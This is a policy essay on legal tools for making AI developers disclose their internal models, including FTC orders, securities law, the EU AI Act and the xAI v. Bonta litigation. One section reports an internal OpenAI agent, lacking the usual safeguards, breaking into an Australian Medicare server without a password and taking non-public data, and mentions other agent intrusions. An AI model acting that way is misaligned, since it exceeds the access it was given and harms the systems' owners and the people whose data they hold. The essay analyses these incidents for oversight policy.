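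**Special reports.** Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and management. The FTC does not have to suspect them of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1950 in a case about salt producers, holding that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that companies are obeying the law. In January 2024 the FTC used it to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. Its staff published general findings a year later.

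The statute covers annual as well as special reports, so the FTC could probably ask every frontier developer the same questions each year without a new law. It would have to keep their trade secrets out of anything it published. Orders that put identical questions to ten or more companies need clearance from the White House budget office, but there are fewer than ten frontier developers. It is unclear whether the commissioners want to ask. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been going on for weeks. The FTC can also demand documents when it investigates possible violations, but only of the laws it enforces, and a concealed speed-up in research may not break any of them.

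Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, securities law has required it to publish regular reports without anyone having to ask for them. Neither those reports nor its other statements may mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important. The company also cannot brief a few favoured analysts and leave everyone else out. This is the only power in the table whose results go straight to the public.

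Securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from those of citizens. A model that could break into hospital computer systems might not affect a company's profits, or might even improve them. Companies also face fairly little legal risk under securities law for staying silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes a statement misleading. A separate rule gives listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack that they judge material, but it concerns attacks on their own systems and would not clearly apply if a company's AI agent broke into someone else's.

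An agency can make disclosure a condition of its contracts. The Pentagon already requires contractors that hold sensitive defence information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and a contractor that lies to get paid can owe triple damages. Similar clauses could require a developer to describe the strongest model it uses internally. The agency's bargaining power depends on whether it can buy elsewhere. The US government relies heavily on SpaceX, and in October 2026 it could not say clearly who had slowed Ukraine's Starshield terminals. The agency also has its own reasons to keep what it learns secret.

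Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, examine the model. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

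A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, which gives the Commission a source other than the companies. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. But all of this depends on whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company, which is unsettled. If it doesn't, the largest fines in the table do not apply to the most secret models.

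### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It tells agencies to set up a scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew that draft on 21 May, after the president worried that it would hold American companies back in competing with China.

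Access to a model is in some ways better than a report about it, because officials can run their own tests. But the 30 days count back from the date a company shares the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April. Under this scheme the government could have expected access on 8 March at the earliest, twelve days after the company's own staff began using the model. If Anthropic had never shared the model, the scheme would not have applied. Biden's order applied from the planning of a training run, and companies could not opt out.

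Companies may find it hard to refuse in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, questions whether the government could use its early access to extract concessions or impose informal requirements. The firm also notes that classified tests and thresholds decide which models the scheme covers, so the public cannot tell which ones should have gone through it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that by September agencies were being sued over their secrecy about how they test frontier models. The group Protect Democracy had criticised the scheme, with some justification. If the government hides its testing as thoroughly as companies hide their models, voters cannot judge the testing or the models.

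A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill on 10 November that would make the reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency. This bill, too, ties the reviews to a model's release.

### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare files

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and took both public and non-public data.

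Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had begun reviewing billions of earlier agent runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face came to light, and its security team recorded the Medicare incident during that review, by 12 August.

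OpenAI then waited four more weeks. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It explained the flaw, said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing. Staff found the email during a routine check of the inbox a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the breach. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before they were ready to.

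Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public about the breach of Australian government websites in late September. OpenAI apologised and agreed to send an executive to a parliamentary inquiry on AI, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). It sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer whose signature had appeared on OpenAI's exit paperwork, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that the delay was wrong. He said OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

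According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents got into at least five federal and state government websites, and it had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon told the committee that the company had found no other Australian cases. He said that keeping models under control now took a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power, a figure developers rarely discuss. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

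### What a state can do about a foreign company

Australia's parliament asked Sam Altman to appear, but he declined, and it had no practical way to make someone in California attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says his absence spared the company much of the publicity. Kwon's evidence was useful because OpenAI chose to be forthcoming, as companies usually do when they have just been caught and want to keep doing business in the country.

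The government has been considering whether the breach broke Australian law. Prosecution would be difficult because computer crimes generally require intent to gain access, and OpenAI describes the incident as an accident. The evidence is also in the United States, so Australian police would need American help to get it.

New legislation looks more promising. The Australian government is considering a compulsory reporting scheme for cybersecurity incidents caused by AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. Australia could impose the duty on any company that sells AI services in the country, as the EU does. It could fine local subsidiaries that ignore the duty and refuse to buy from companies that do not comply. But a small market has limited leverage, and the government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, which gives it a reason to regulate them lightly.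 Joining other countries in a common reporting standard would help with both problems, because a developer could not threaten to leave all of them.

Companies can report faster. After OpenAI's agents got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company told the state within 48 hours. It could do so because it had started monitoring training runs as they happened.

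### Officials who do not know what to ask

In most of these cases, a government began asking questions after a company or a journalist had revealed something. Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in early December 2026 about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, five weeks after a newspaper reported it. The Australian inquiry called OpenAI because of an email the company had sent. A subpoena has to describe the documents being sought, which is hard to do for a model nobody has heard of. These powers can therefore expose a shallow secret, which outsiders know is being kept, but they are nearly useless against a deep one, which outsiders don't know exists.

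Officials can get round this by regularly asking general questions. Without waiting for a leak, the FTC and, while the Defense Production Act lasts, the president could each ask every frontier developer to describe the most capable model it uses internally and how that model differs from the ones on sale. Companies will call this a fishing expedition, which would be fair if the questions covered every project. But answering a few questions in confidence would be a small burden on a few companies compared with the harm the answers could prevent.

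Even a truthful answer contains only what the company knows. In July 2026 OpenAI could have truthfully told the Australian government that it knew of no breach in Australia. It found out by going back through its records. By October that search covered about 50 million gigabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic also had to search before it could answer. It says it checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such breaches in Australia. A regulator should therefore ask a company which of its agents' records it has checked and which it has not.

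## xAI's suit against California and the case for ordinary confidentiality

A government that makes an AI company disclose something may be taking its property or forcing it to speak, and the United States Constitution limits both. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has raised both objections to a California law about training data. The law doesn't apply to models that a company keeps to itself, but the courts' rulings will affect what a state can make developers reveal about those models too. xAI also argues more broadly that AI companies are entitled to the same secrecy as any other business. There are good arguments for this, some of them better than the ones in the suit.

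### The law and the suit

California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a law blog's long extract from the first ruling, lists twelve topics the summary must cover. They include where the data came from, roughly how many items there are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence but has no exception for trade secrets.

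xAI sued on 29 December 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it wants the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently stop the state's attorney general from enforcing it. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement against it until the case is over. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the claims.

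The first concerns the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. xAI says that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets, which it protects with confidentiality agreements and strict limits on employee access. It gives the example of legal data. Most developers get court decisions from the courts' websites, and one that finds a less obvious source has an advantage until its rivals hear about it. Publication would destroy this advantage, and California offers no payment.

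xAI argues that this is a per se taking, one so direct that a court need not weigh the state's reasons, because a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out. If the court prefers to weigh them, xAI adds that it began investing in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and expected the law to protect its secrets.

Second, xAI claims that the First Amendment protects the freedom to withhold facts as well as opinions. It also claims that the law discriminates by viewpoint, partly because a legislative analysis said the law would help people find bias in training data. Third, xAI claims that the law is too vague to follow. The law does not define "dataset", for instance, or specify whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

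### The rulings so far

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that xAI had the right to sue, since California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, and that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had mostly described how the industry works, without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". It is fair to expect specifics, because a company can usually show a judge the details under seal.

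The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal decided that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries it requires describe a product people might use. Someone who wants medical advice from a model, for example, might reasonably ask whether it was trained on medical data. The state therefore had to satisfy an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to claim that no consumer could use the summaries, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence. He rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" easily in its own complaint.

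AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls the decision the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. This slightly overstates the ruling, since the judge only declined to suspend the law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The three judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

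The law applies while the case continues. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports California, says Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. If so, at least two of xAI's strongest rivals do not expect publishing a summary of their training data to ruin them.

### When disclosure takes property

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell its pesticides, and it objected to provisions that let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The outcome depended on what Monsanto had reason to expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute promised to protect trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be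 a taking. Disclosing data submitted later was not, because Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit the data in return for permission to sell. The Court also refused to block the law, since a company can sue for compensation afterwards.

A legislature could follow *Monsanto* by announcing its rules before developers train the models they cover. The comparison is weaker for a model that stays inside the company, because its developer needs no permission to use it and so gets nothing in exchange for disclosure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Court added that the government cannot treat the chance to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit and demand a constitutional right in return. But Monsanto objected to what the agency did with its data after receiving them. If a developer reports to officials who must keep the report confidential,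 its rivals learn nothing and the secret keeps its value, so a taking would be hard to show.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is closer to xAI's complaint. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and let the state publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The federal appeals court for New England held that this was an unconstitutional taking. xAI quotes the lead opinion's requirement that a state show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets.

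A brand's ingredient list is nearly a recipe, and a detailed inventory of training data is close to one. A statement that a model can break into hospital networks is different, because rivals could not build the model from it and hospitals could act on it. It might still have commercial value, since rivals could learn from it how far ahead the developer is, so a court would want a specific reason for publishing it. But *Reilly* should be little obstacle to a legislature that asks about a model's abilities and not the methods behind them.

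### When disclosure compels speech

Disputes about compelled speech often depend on how strict a test the court applies. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Under this test, a state could require a developer that sells a model to publish its test scores. Bernal was tempted to apply it to AB 2013 but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He applied a stricter test, under which California won the first round.

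*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the lenient test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Supreme Court thought the requirement probably unconstitutional, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and abortion was a controversial subject. xAI cites the case to argue for strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which few laws survive. But the majority did not need that test, because it found that the notice failed even an intermediate one. The case is a good reason to make AI developers report facts about their own models rather than repeat the state's opinions about AI.

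In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's company X, formerly Twitter, challenged a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused an injunction in 2023, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2024 for the reports on those categories. It held that the reports made companies take positions on contested political questions, and it applied strict scrutiny. A law that made an AI developer explain whether its model was politically biased would run into the same problem, whereas the number of hours a model works without supervision is a factual matter.

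The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026, in a case about two Californian climate laws. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) reports that companies must disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these as factual information that affects dealings in a company's securities. But it blocked requirements to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and to publish an assessment of climate-related financial risk. The panel hearing xAI's case cited this ruling and a 2025 decision about Oregon's drug-price reporting law at the November hearing.

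The climate ruling strengthens the legal case for some disclosure duties and weakens it for others. The number of models a company uses internally, or the share of its computing power that goes to them, is information about its own operations. A published assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk report the court blocked, and California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish summaries of such assessments when they release models.

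Judges have been allowing these laws because they inform buyers and investors. A model that nobody can buy has no buyers to inform, although investors in a listed company such as Anthropic may want to know about it. The political reason for disclosure, that people should know about a power that could be used against them, doesn't fit well with commercial speech. A law justified only by that reason might face strict scrutiny. It could still survive if it aimed to prevent, say, a large cyberattack and required no more disclosure than necessary.

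Laws that require private reports to officials are probably safer from free-speech challenges. PPC Land notes that Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public directly, like AB 2013, from laws that make it report to a government. But confidential reporting doesn't remove the speech problem, since *X Corp.* concerned reports to an attorney general.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and suggests that a ruling on property or vagueness grounds would do less damage to other laws. California wants the judges to apply a more lenient test than Bernal did. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organisation's brief in the case, which also asks for a relaxed test when a law promotes accurate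 information about commercial products.

The table gives a rough forecast of how American courts would treat four possible duties, as things stood in late November 2026.

| Duty on the developer | Property objection | Speech objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell officials in confidence what an internal model can do | Weak | Fairly weak, if the report is factual |
| Publish a short factual summary of the same abilities | Moderate, because it reveals the company's position in the race | Weak for a model on sale, stronger for an internal one |
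| Publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk | Weak, if it may redact secrets | Strong, after the climate ruling |
| Publish its training methods in detail | Strong | Strong, since consumers hardly need them |

### Should AI companies be treated like any other business?

A law can be constitutional and still unfair, so it matters whether frontier developers should owe the public more than other companies do. xAI opens its motion by noting that companies have relied on trade secrets to develop fertilisers, aircraft parts and soft drinks, and it calls AI "no different". Chip designers, drug companies and aerospace firms make a stronger comparison, because they also hold knowledge that could shift power between states, and general law lets them keep it secret.

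Drug and aircraft companies must share trade secrets with their regulators, which do not publish them. American drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their laboratory data and trial plans before first testing a new drug on people. Aircraft makers must show the Federal Aviation Administration their designs and test results to get an aircraft certified. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the agency about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. If AI companies want the same treatment as these industries, they should expect to report much more in confidence than California now requires.

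Some duties begin with possession, so a reporting duty could cover an unreleased model even if the model is more like a compound in a freezer than a drug its maker wants to test or sell. A laboratory that holds anthrax or certain other dangerous agents must register with the federal government even if it never sells anything, and must report any theft or escape. Chipmakers are a better example for those who want AI developers treated like other companies. Nvidia needs a licence to export its strongest chips to some countries, but it doesn't have to tell officials about a design still in the laboratory. That design cannot affect anyone, whereas a model that employees already use can, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. Equal treatment is therefore an argument against imposing a duty on a product merely because it is called AI, and against making developers publish designs that companies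 in other industries may keep secret.

xAI argues that companies won't spend heavily on new products if others can copy them. The Supreme Court gave similar reasons for protecting trade secrets in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), where a company had spent more than $1 million learning to grow large crystals for detecting radiation and former employees had taken the process to a competitor. This is a sound argument against forcing companies to publish their processes, but a much weaker one against requiring confidential reports of what a model can do, since the company keeps its process. CAIDP adds that xAI's claimed secrets concern personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. Those people may not have agreed to have their material kept as a trade secret, so the investment xAI wants to protect is not entirely its own.

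*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this argument mathematically. Teams with different levels of capability compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much safety work to do, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, but the less safety work it has done, the likelier a disaster. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to do less safety work, whereas one that is unsure of the gap may be more careful.

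The result is a serious argument against publishing detailed capability scores as soon as a company has them. But it depends on a simple model in which one team wins everything and no government can intervene. It also concerns only what racers know about each other, so it is not an argument against the confidential reports that Charnock and colleagues propose, or against telling a government, as the fission physicists did.

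Even confidential reports carry a risk, because each copy of a secret can be stolen. In 2020 hackers working for Russia got into the email systems of the Treasury and Commerce departments. Reports to officials should therefore describe abilities and safeguards in general terms and leave out the model's weights and the training method.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to develop new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He argues that policies built around worst cases prevent a lot of good. Many of AI's feared powers are still predictions. For example, no AI company has automated all its research, though one might someday. Legislators should hesitate to license, break up or take over companies because of predictions. Requiring reports is a much smaller burden,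 and reports are how officials would learn whether a compelling case exists. Burke similarly required proof of abuse before Parliament took away a chartered power, but not before it asked for an account. Some of the feared powers already exist, as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities showed. Thierer's presumption is still a good reason to exempt small developers from reporting duties if their models lack such powers.

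Officials could misuse what they learn about AI capabilities. An agency that knew what every developer could do might favour friendly companies, or press the others to change what their models say. xAI claims that California wants to influence its models' opinions through their data. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this, but officials elsewhere could try it. An intelligence agency told about a model that finds software flaws might prefer to exploit the flaws instead of having them repaired.

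This argument is stronger than AI companies' critics usually admit, and confidentiality makes the risk of misuse worse because voters cannot see what officials do with the reports. American tax law provides a partial answer. After Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against its enemies, Congress let the government keep collecting returns but in 1976 strictly limited who could see them and for what purpose. A reporting law for AI could set similar limits and send each report to at least two bodies that do not answer to the same person. Without these protections, the fear of misuse is a good reason to oppose a reporting law.

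In a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners and should make money for them within the rules of society. He argued that executives who spend the owners' money on public causes are in effect taxing the owners, which only a government may do. On this view, an AI company must obey the law and be honest with the public, and otherwise answers to its customers and shareholders.

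Friedman's argument counts against the idea that companies have a moral duty to volunteer their secrets, but not against a law requiring disclosure, since he accepted that governments write the rules. It also creates a difficulty for developers that claim to protect the public. For reasons of public safety, Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview and when everyone else would hear about it. Friedman thought an executive who makes such choices becomes "in effect a public employee" and should be chosen through a political process.

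Markets do little to control a model that has no customers, and owners may gain from a hidden lead. The law depends on people knowing enough to complain. Katyal calls it "information insulation" when companies use trade secrecy to keep their algorithms from people who challenge them. People affected by a secret model are in an even weaker position because they don't know there is anything to challenge.

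In *Secret Government*, Kogelmann (2021) argues that publicity has costs even for governments, which owe people openness more clearly than companies do. He cites *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019), in which James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argue that when Congress opened its committees and recorded more votes in the 1970s, lobbyists benefited most, because they could check whether legislators had kept their promises, while voters rarely looked. The convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors, and James Madison later said that open debates would have prevented any agreement.

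The same can happen inside a company. Engineers who expect the public to read their worries about a model may stop writing them down, and a board may argue less frankly about whether to release it. This is a good reason to keep such discussions private, in most cases even from a regulator, and also a reason to let officials discuss a company's report with its engineers in confidence. But Madison's defence of closed debates covers only the discussion. The convention of 1787 published its draft, which the states could reject, while a developer that hides a model's existence keeps the result secret as well as the discussion.
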